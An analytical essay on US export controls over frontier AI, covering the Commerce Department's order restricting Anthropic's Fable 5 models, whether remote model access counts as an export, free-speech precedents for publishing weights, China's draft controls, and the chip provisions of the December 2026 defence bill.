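Some observers suspected another motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Just Security noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and Rozenshtein cited reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. However, the government soon asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, which suggests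 that the worry about hacking was real, although this was a request and not a legal order like the one Anthropic received.

### Whether using a model is an export

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was a section of ECRA on emerging technologies essential to national security. It helps the government that the section allows the Secretary to impose interim controls, expressly including by informing a person that a licence is required. But the section applies to technologies that the executive has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. On 18 June, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process before it treated the models as an emerging technology. Kessler's testimony the next month makes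 it unlikely that it had.

The other ground was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of unacceptable risk some factual basis, but found no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person in every country.

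If the possibility of diversion were enough to justify a restriction, BIS could use a rule about a few countries to cut off the whole world, and the list of countries would have no purpose. The government could argue that a customer in Canada could pass the model's answers to a Chinese spy agency, but almost any product can be diverted from any country.

Both grounds also assume that using a model over a network is an export. The law is fairly clear for weights, since a company that gives a copy to a foreign engineer has probably released technology to that person. But Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, never the weights.

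BIS had long treated comparable services as outside its control. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown reported that companies widely relied on them. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power the executive already has.

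The deemed-export rule creates another difficulty for the government because it applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The rule also does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

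Commerce's most promising reply relies on distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If a rival can rebuild part of a model from enough answers, selling those answers might amount to releasing the technology slowly. Harvard Law Review compared this with object code, arguing that if the possibility of laborious reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make providing model access one. The comparison is imperfect because distillation is now routine, while reverse engineering often is not. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so Commerce's argument would better support limiting very heavy users than banning all foreigners.

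Rozenshtein considered another theory, that the model's answer is itself the controlled technology. Export regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build one might qualify, and the provider clearly releases it to the user. This theory fits the government's stated concern about hacking better than the others do. But it covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the entire model, including harmless uses such as help with cover letters and tax forms. To justify that, the government would need to show that Fable 5's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, which it and Anthropic disagreed about. Lutnick also did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone build.

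Anthropic's legal position also had a weakness. The Harvard Law Review suggested that the company might rely on an exception for software already widely distributed to the public. That would be awkward to combine with its better argument, that users never receive the model.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the court to cancel the order. The company relied on Fable 5, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other laws. This is one of the few arguments that ECRA leaves open to anyone challenging an export control.

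Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The suit therefore did not resolve whether remote access is an export, and the Commerce Department can still send another letter on the same grounds.

BIS avoided the problem in its November 2026 rule on rented computing power by requiring a licence for the chips themselves, which export law plainly covers. When a closed model stays on American servers, there is no equivalent shipment to control.

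### The unpublished framework

The June letters made the voluntary framework in Trump's executive order harder to refuse. When a committee member asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler said developers had now learned that BIS could restrict a model's spread if they ignored the order's procedure, according to S&P Global.

On 26 June, the day Anthropic regained part of its business, OpenAI announced that it had shown its next models, the GPT-5.6 generation, to the government and would first release them only to a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step toward a wider release within weeks. Axios reported that the company did not consider such reviews sustainable.

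The government had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

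The pressure on developers can fairly be called "licensing", since a developer that skips the early review now risks a letter that could shut down its model worldwide. Unlike in an ordinary licensing system, however, developers cannot read the criteria in advance or hold officials to them afterwards. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS identify which technical features make a model dangerous and publish a temporary entry for them on the Commerce Control List. This would bring the system closer to ordinary licensing, because every developer would face the same threshold, as they would have under the Diffusion Rule.

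### Weights that are already public

Anthropic could obey Lutnick within hours because it controlled every running copy of its models. A developer that has published its weights cannot do the same, because people in many countries will have saved the file on their own machines and can run it without contacting the developer again. They can also train the model a little further to remove its safeguards, then share the altered version. The government could order an American developer to take down the original file and pursue American websites that host it, but existing copies would keep working.

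US controls are even harder to apply to foreign developers. Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, is based in Beijing and regularly publishes its models' weights. The US licence requirement on Fable 5 did not limit the use of Kimi.

American export regulations generally do not apply to software and technology that their owner has already published, and the Diffusion Rule followed that principle. To keep dangerous weights from spreading, the government would therefore have to stop the developer of an open-weight model before publication. American courts considered a similar restriction in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to publish encryption software online.

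### Encryption and free speech

The State Department then classed strong encryption software as a munition, so putting it on the internet, where foreigners could download it, counted as exporting arms. Phil Karn, an engineer, tested this policy with a cryptography textbook that had encryption programs printed in it. Officials let him export the book but not a disk with the same programs. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington sided with the government. The judge reasoned that even if the First Amendment protected the programs as speech, officials were restricting the disk because it could encrypt messages, not because of any ideas it might express.

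Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had more success. In 1999 two of the three appeals judges in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They found that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. They also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that no deadline applied once an application went to the President, and that applicants had little chance to challenge a refusal in court. The full appeals court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a decision.

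In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling that still stands, another appeals court sided with Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may regulate what code does if the restriction serves a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

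These decisions offer developers of open-weight models only limited help. The judges protected source code because people write and read it. Training produces weights automatically, and nobody can read an argument in several hundred billion numbers. Weights look more like object code, and the judges who ruled for Bernstein expressly declined to decide whether object code is speech.

There is still a reasonable case for protecting weights as speech. Researchers publish weights so that others can study a model, check claims about it and build on it, which is how scientists communicate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court held that a program does not lose protection just because it consists of instructions to a machine. But the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

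A court that followed *Junger* and *Corley* would probably treat a control on weights as a regulation of their function. The government would have to show that the danger was substantial and the control no broader than necessary, which would be difficult if equally capable weights were already free to download. Its case might be weaker still on procedure, because the *Bernstein* judges objected to a published licensing system with a deadline at most stages, and a private letter with no stated criteria would give officials even more discretion.

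Users of closed models have a different claim, based on their freedom to ask questions and read the answers. Legion made a version of this argument under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the President from using emergency powers to block "informational materials". According to Harvard Law Review, Fable 5's answers arguably qualify. But Lutnick relied on ECRA, which has no such provision, so the argument would matter most if a president tried to restrict a model through economic sanctions.

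### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not remote access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

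Under this draft, a Chinese company could let customers in Singapore use a restricted model over the internet, but it would need permission to install the model on servers there. Lutnick's June letter restricted both. The Chinese draft is closer to the older American position in BIS's advisory opinions and the Diffusion Rule, which distinguished handing over a technology from selling a service that uses it.

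The draft suits China's AI companies, many of which have attracted foreign users by publishing their weights. But companies must still register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

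## What the bills in Congress would do

On 8 December 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, released the text of the annual defence policy bill, the NDAA. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill is more than 4,000 pages long and that the House could vote on it that week. The Senate must then pass it and the President sign it. As of 9 December neither house had voted on it.

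The bill contains three chip measures that members of Congress first introduced separately, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act limits which AI chips companies can sell to China and requires BIS to tell Congress about licences before it grants them. The Chip Security Act requires checks on where exported chips end up. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines.

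### Three versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after President Trump announced the H200 deal. The first version, H.R. 6875, would have halted chip sales to China until the Commerce Department delivered a strategy to Congress. BIS could then have licensed any chip unless Congress blocked the sale.

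In June 2026 Mast offered a tougher version as an amendment to the defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept that review for weaker chips but required BIS to deny every licence for the strongest ones. The December text also has a ban and a review, with shorter time limits, according to *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo (부산일보).

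| | Bill of December 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 | House text of 8 December 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the strongest chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| When BIS may change the thresholds | 18 months after Commerce delivers its strategy | 24 months after Commerce delivers its strategy | After 18 months |
| Notice to Congress before BIS grants a licence | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | At least 15 days |
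| Cap on sales of weaker chips to China | None | None | Half of the same chip's supply to US customers |

The December text would make BIS wait 18 months before changing the performance threshold, according to the Busan Ilbo. After that, companies could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China only if BIS raised the threshold and then granted a licence. News reports often describe the text as an 18-month ban on the chips, which is slightly misleading because the ban would continue if BIS left the threshold alone.

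### What BIS would have to do

The June amendment covers sales to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies to any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of these countries, wherever the buyer is. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would therefore need a licence under the statute. For future sales, this would settle the dispute over whether the Trump administration accidentally opened a gap for such subsidiaries in 2025.

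The amendment defines two groups of chips. A chip is "covered" if BIS already lists it under entry 3A090 or 4A090, if it is functionally similar to a listed chip, or if it meets any of several thresholds. Most of the thresholds come from BIS's 2023 rule, but the amendment adds tests for memory bandwidth (1,400 gigabytes per second), the speed of connections to other chips (1,100), and the two combined (1,700). A "restricted" chip is a covered chip that also meets a higher set of thresholds. Both groups exclude ordinary central processors and chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

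BIS would have to deny every application to sell a restricted chip to a buyer from a listed country. For other covered chips, it could grant a licence only after sending Congress the application, the proposed licence and several certifications. It also could not issue general licences, which let companies ship without applying for each sale, so every sale would come before Congress.

BIS might find the certifications hard to give. It would have to certify that it could verify and enforce its conditions, and that the buyer did not and would not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities of a country of concern. The June version also requires that the US government have "no information indicating" such support. BIS would probably struggle to certify this for Tencent, Alibaba or Baidu, because they are on the Pentagon's list.

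BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the US lead over China in total installed computing power. A strict reading would rule out almost any large sale, since each chip adds to China's total. BIS could argue that a few thousand chips make no meaningful difference. A court would probably not settle the question, because the new section would be part of ECRA, which exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Two other certifications concern national security in general and the supply of chips and memory to American buyers. BIS would have to send Congress the analysis behind all the certifications.

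On the day the amendment became law, it would cancel every existing licence to sell covered chips to these buyers. Companies could no longer ship the undelivered chips among the roughly 879,000 that BIS had approved for China. Until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", BIS would also have to reject each new application within one business day. The strategy would have to assess, among other things, whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips.

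The amendment sets no deadline for this strategy. A Secretary of Commerce who wanted to resume sales could deliver it quickly, and BIS could then grant its first licence about six weeks later, after the 14 days and the 30-day notice to Congress. If the Secretary opposed sales, he or she could delay the strategy. The 24-month wait before BIS can change the thresholds also starts when the strategy is delivered, so the thresholds could stay fixed for much longer than two years.

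After those 24 months, BIS could change the thresholds if it found no harm to national security, consulted two congressional committees and updated the strategy. A majority of the interagency Operating Committee would also have to agree. Commerce chooses the committee's chair, who currently decides licence disputes, so requiring a majority vote would weaken the department's control. It would do less to limit the President, who appoints the heads of all the departments involved.

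One part of the amendment would loosen export controls. American companies that BIS designates as trusted could send covered chips to most of the world without the licences that BIS's regional and end-use rules now require, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. The exemption would not cover Hong Kong, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10%, screen its customers and pass annual checks. This would mainly help large cloud companies, which build data centres abroad and rent out the computing power.

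### Four chips under the June thresholds

The June amendment restricts a chip if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The limits are lower for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026: a TPP of 4,800, a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

The table applies these tests to three Nvidia chips and an invented one. The invented chip scores 5,000 on an 800-square-millimetre die, so its density is 5,000 ÷ 800, or 6.25. The H200 uses the same processor die as the H100, so both have a density of about 19.4.

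| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Result | Deciding clause of the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Reviewable | (a)(6)(A)(ii)(IV): memory bandwidth of 1,400 or more |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Reviewable | (a)(6)(A)(ii)(I): score of 4,800 or more |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Not needed | 8,000 | Banned | (a)(9)(A)(i)(I): score of 21,000 or more |
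| Invented chip, first marketed in 2027 | 5,000 | 6.25 | 3,000 | Banned | (a)(9)(A)(ii)(I): new chip with a score of 4,800 or more |

"Reviewable" here means that BIS could approve the sale once the temporary prohibition ended. Until then, BIS would have to reject applications for all four chips.

The amendment covers the H20 only because of the memory test. The chip would need a licence by law, rather than by private letter as in 2025, and BIS could not withdraw the requirement on its own.

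BIS could license the H200 but would have to refuse the hypothetical newer chip, even though the H200's processing score is more than three times as high. For older chips, Mast's amendment uses the same score limit that BIS set in January 2026, 21,000, so it leaves the H200 deal open to review while preventing Nvidia from designing a successor for China. The ban has no memory test, which leaves some room to design around it. A new chip with the H20's processing score and density but faster memory would be reviewable rather than banned.

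The December text probably does not change the result for the B200 or the H200. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text would ban Blackwell exports to China. 부산일보 reports that weaker controlled chips could still go there under certain conditions. But early press accounts give no numerical thresholds and do not say whether the lower limits for new chips remain.

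The result for the H20 may well be different. Under the reported cap, a company could send China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it supplies to American customers. Nvidia made the H20 for China and has few or no American customers for it, so the cap would allow almost no exports. The same would be true of any new chip designed only for the Chinese market, even one the ban did not cover.

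### Why blocking a licence takes two-thirds of Congress

For chips that BIS could license, the June amendment gives Congress 30 days to enact a joint resolution prohibiting the sale. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both houses and then go to the President, who can sign or veto it. Since the administration would have proposed the licence, a president who supported the sale would almost certainly veto the resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

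Congress cannot avoid the veto by writing a law that lets one or both houses cancel an executive decision without the President's signature. It used to write such laws, but in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that a congressional action with the force of law must pass both houses and go to the President. Congress reviews major arms sales under the same constraint.

The December 2025 bill at least made it easier to force a vote. It borrowed the fast-track procedure in arms-sales law, which limits Senate debate and lets senators bring a resolution to the floor if a committee holds it back. It also gave such resolutions priority in the House. The June amendment dropped both provisions. Party leaders who control the schedule could therefore ignore a resolution, and opponents in the Senate could use a filibuster, which usually takes 60 votes to end.

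The deadline is also tight. The Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If the President used all of them, Congress might have less than three weeks of the 30 days to pass the resolution and override the veto. If the December text has the same kind of deadline but only 15 days of notice, Congress might have three or four days. The June amendment doubles the notice period for applications that arrive between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away, but as written it still requires Congress to enact its resolution within the first 30 days.

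The notice may be more useful to Congress than the resolution. Congress can already pass a law to block a sale, but it usually does not know who is buying, because ECRA keeps licence applications confidential. Under the amendment, two committees would learn the buyer, the quantity and BIS's reasons before the chips were shipped. They could then hold hearings, question officials or threaten the department's budget without the President's signature.

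Unlike the review, the outright ban needs no further vote. A president who wanted to allow H200 sales could do so with the support of 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto. To allow Blackwell sales while the statutory thresholds were in force, the same president would need Congress to change the law, which would take majorities in both houses and probably 60 votes in the Senate. The ban therefore limits the executive much more than the review does, but only for the strongest chips and only until BIS can change the thresholds.

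### Tracking exported chips

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch AI chips that are exported legally from the United States and then diverted to banned buyers. Under the December text, AI chips for foreign data centres would need a security feature that helps verify whether they have been diverted. 부산일보 (Busan Ilbo) notes that this could affect South Korean companies that buy Nvidia chips, so the requirement could apply to many buyers with no connection to China.

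One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could add a delay to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. A chip in Beijing could not reply to a server in Singapore quickly enough to pass as being in Singapore.

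This method can show that a chip has probably moved, but not who is using it. A Chinese company could rent the chip over the internet without moving it from its approved location, which is why Congress is also considering controls on remote access.

### Chipmaking machines

The MATCH Act targets China's ability to make its own AI chips. The December text names the Dutch company ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuits by shining deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water. It also names advanced chip-bonding equipment, which manufacturers use to build high-bandwidth memory. BIS restricted exports of that memory to China in 2024, so controls on the bonding equipment would make it harder for China to produce a substitute.

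ASML and several other suppliers are outside the United States, so the act would put pressure on their governments. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to issue regulations. If an ally did not adopt similar restrictions, the department would extend American controls to equipment from that country. The Busan Ilbo reports that the Dutch government has called the act's reach beyond American borders unacceptable.

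Supporters have already made concessions. In the December text, the new country-wide equipment controls exempt factories that foreign companies already own and operate in China, if the owner's headquarters and parent company are outside the countries of concern. This should protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing plants. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the act was weaker than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several important machines that suppliers can currently sell to China.

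### Rented chips

The Remote Access Security Act began as a separate bill to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate did not take it up that month. In November, members were urging Congress to pass it and at least three other chip bills, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

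Press accounts of the December text describe a similar requirement, though they do not list this bill by name. Chinese companies would need a Commerce Department licence to use advanced chips in foreign data centres above a certain amount of computing power. BIS's November 2026 rule already has such a limit, but applies it through licences for the chips themselves. A statute would give the department clearer authority over the rental itself and prevent a later administration from dropping the requirement by rule.

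Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced a milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### Power over models

These provisions on rented chips do not clearly settle whether a foreign customer's use of an American model counts as an export, the question raised by the June 2026 letters to Anthropic. A Chinese company that rents chips can train or run its own model on them, while a customer who sends questions to Fable 5 never controls the chips.

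The December text does address distillation. According to 부산일보, the government would have 210 days to decide whether to put certain participants in distillation on an export blacklist, including operators of the fake-account networks that collect a model's answers in bulk. This power would be much narrower than the one Lutnick claimed in June, because it would cover people who extract a model's abilities but not ordinary foreign customers.

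Anthropic had also been circulating a broader proposal, a confidential draft that Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter needed no court approval, so the draft would have made a similar shutdown much harder, at least under the new law. But unless the draft also restricted the use of ECRA, the Commerce Department could still try to use an export letter.

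Safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the main AI safety bill before Congress. It did not require outside evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The court requirement would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it could also delay action on a dangerous model if officials had strong suspicions but limited proof. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this balance because the government had shut off its models.

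### How the chip measures entered the defence bill

Legislators like to attach controversial bills to the NDAA, the annual defence bill, because Congress passes it every year. The previous attempt to use it for chip controls, the GAIN AI Act, failed in 2025. The act would have given American customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the NDAA but the House did not, according to *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*. Microsoft, a very large buyer of chips, supported the act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it.

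Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act with White House support, The Business Times reported. Negotiators left the act out of the final agreement, MeriTalk confirmed. BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 still protects American orders in a similar way, as does the supply certification in Mast's June amendment.

The three measures in the 2026 bill had considerable support before the scandal at Nvidia later that year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January by 42 votes to 2, and by July it had advanced versions of all three bills with support from both parties. That month senators agreed to include them in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate and worked with Elizabeth Warren,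 a Massachusetts Democrat, to get the measures included. The Senate version cut the waiting period for Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months, the figure now in the House text.

Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill in July because of its cost and the war with Iran, not because of the chip measures. Beijing condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the measures. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

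US officials suspect Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, of diverting chips to China, which the company denies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that there was a "developing consensus" in Congress on limiting China's access to advanced chips. Reuters reported that members were angry at Lutnick because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to its export blacklist.

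Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, and he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, had not signalled support for the chip measures before he endorsed them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Because his committee oversees export controls in the Senate, his approval allowed negotiators to put the measures in the final bill.

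The order of events suggests that the hearing did less to revive the package than several news reports say. Scott approved the measures before the hearing began, so Huang's answers that day cannot explain his decision, though the scandal and the approaching testimony may well explain it. They also made it politically harder for Nvidia to repeat its 2025 campaign. But the House committee and senior senators had backed the measures months earlier, and the scandal mostly helped the package past its remaining obstacles.

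Attaching the measures to the defence bill also makes a veto less likely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wants the bill's military spending and will "have to sign" almost anything attached to it. That is probably too strong, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, though Congress overrode him within days. Congress would find it much harder to assemble the same two-thirds majorities later to block a single shipment of H200s.

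## The case for Congress setting the controls

Republicans and Democrats have both sponsored bills to write chip controls into law, for partly different reasons. Brian Mast, the Republican who introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House, compares AI chips with weapons. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), he argued that Congress should oversee chip sales to adversaries as it has overseen major foreign arms sales since 1976. Arms sale review is a weaker check than his comparison suggests, because when he made it Congress had never blocked a sale by joint resolution. His cosponsor Rick Crawford, who chairs the House intelligence committee, stated the aim more bluntly: "We must starve China of the compute they need to compete."

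In the Senate, Jim Banks presents his version as support for President Trump. His office says the bill would write the administration's own ban on the most advanced chips into law for 18 months, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren, were among the original cosponsors, and Democrats tend to describe it as a restraint on Trump. Roll Call reported that Warren said in September that Congress should set AI export policy through legislation, not leave it to talks that include technology executives.

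The House bill also has support from outside groups, including FDD Action, the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports".

Much of these supporters' argument is for tight controls, whoever sets them. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A president who agreed could refuse the licences without any new law. Banks also cites a survey in which 57% of Americans favoured strictly limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% were against, but that result doesn't show which branch they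 want to set the limits. To justify a statute, supporters also need a reason to distrust the executive with the decision.

### Controls as something to trade

Many supporters of congressional control object to the president bargaining with export controls. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". There is some evidence for his charge. Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to a deal on rare-earth magnets, and the administration reportedly shelved its Affiliates Rule under pressure from Beijing.

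Nvidia's leaders have since described under questioning how Trump arrived at the H200 payment. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told House members on 1 December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang proposed 15%, and Trump decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified the next day that Trump had asked what would happen to the business at 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%. Teter said the stated rationale for the H200 charge was that more money should go to the Treasury (Bardella, 2026, *THE AGENDA*). That rationale is a reason to sell more chips and is unrelated to what they might do for the Chinese military.

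The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, saw this problem in the earlier 15% arrangement. A government that earns money from a sale has an incentive to approve it even if it might do harm, and to ask other companies for similar fees. The conflict of interest would grow if the government bought a stake in Nvidia, an idea Trump said in December he had thought about, because it would then own part of a company whose licence applications it decides.

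White House spokesperson Kush Desai rejected the charge of weakness, telling Roll Call that the administration had built "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". The November rule on rented chips gives that claim some support, but the approval of more than 879,000 chips for China counts against it.

Congress bargains too: to get the chip measures into the defence bill, sponsors weakened the controls on chipmaking machines and left the H200 open to licensing. But Congress makes such concessions in a published text and would have to pass another law to change them, while a president can renegotiate the terms at every summit. Even under the AI OVERWATCH Act, however, a president could offer Beijing H200 licences.

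### Private letters and sudden reversals

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at a July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. He said it should instead use transparent rules that apply equally to everyone, according to S&P Global. The June letter to Anthropic is his best example, because it restricted two models while competitors kept selling models that could find the same software flaws.

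A published BIS rule would also treat companies equally, without a vote in Congress. But ECRA lets BIS choose between a rule and a letter, so only Congress can make it use rules. The AI OVERWATCH Act would not require BIS to use rules. Its June version limits the licences BIS may grant, but BIS could still impose stricter requirements on one company by letter.

A statute doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. In 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. Congress can therefore single out a company, and a president who dislikes a law can decline to enforce it. A chip ban would face the same risk, though an exporter might hesitate to rely on a promise of non-enforcement that a later administration could disown.

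Legislation allows public debate, but the defence bill is a poor example because House members may have only days to read the final text. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged members to leave the chip measures out. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee had considered and voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act eleven months earlier, which gave it more scrutiny than any of the letters had before they took effect.

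Companies also have trouble planning when policy reverses as quickly as it did on the H20, in about three months. The defence bill would fix the thresholds for 18 months. AI customers face similar uncertainty. After the June shutdown, eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* observed that if a model can become unavailable overnight, buyers have to consider the geopolitics of where it comes from.

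But a predictable rule can still be bad for a company, and a fixed threshold can go out of date. The June version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would also have caused an abrupt change by cancelling existing licences on the day it became law. Nvidia has lobbied against the measures, so it would evidently rather have an uncertain chance of selling to China than a definite ban. The planning argument is stronger for American and allied customers, who want to know what they can buy, than for Nvidia, which sells most of the chips.

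### One office or two houses

Nvidia has had unusually close access to the officials who decide its licences. Sources told CBS News that Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Lutnick (*Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*). Teter also told Congress that a senior Commerce official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. He sent a draft to prospective buyers and put their edits into a proposal for Washington, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). Agencies often consult the companies they regulate about which conditions are workable, but here the Chinese customers had a chance to edit security terms that Congress and the public had not seen.

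One official may even be able to delay the President's decisions. Unnamed sources told Caputo and Curi (*Scoop*, 2026) that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's China sales three times and that Lutnick had stalled them. The Commerce Department denies the Oval Office confrontation the sources described.

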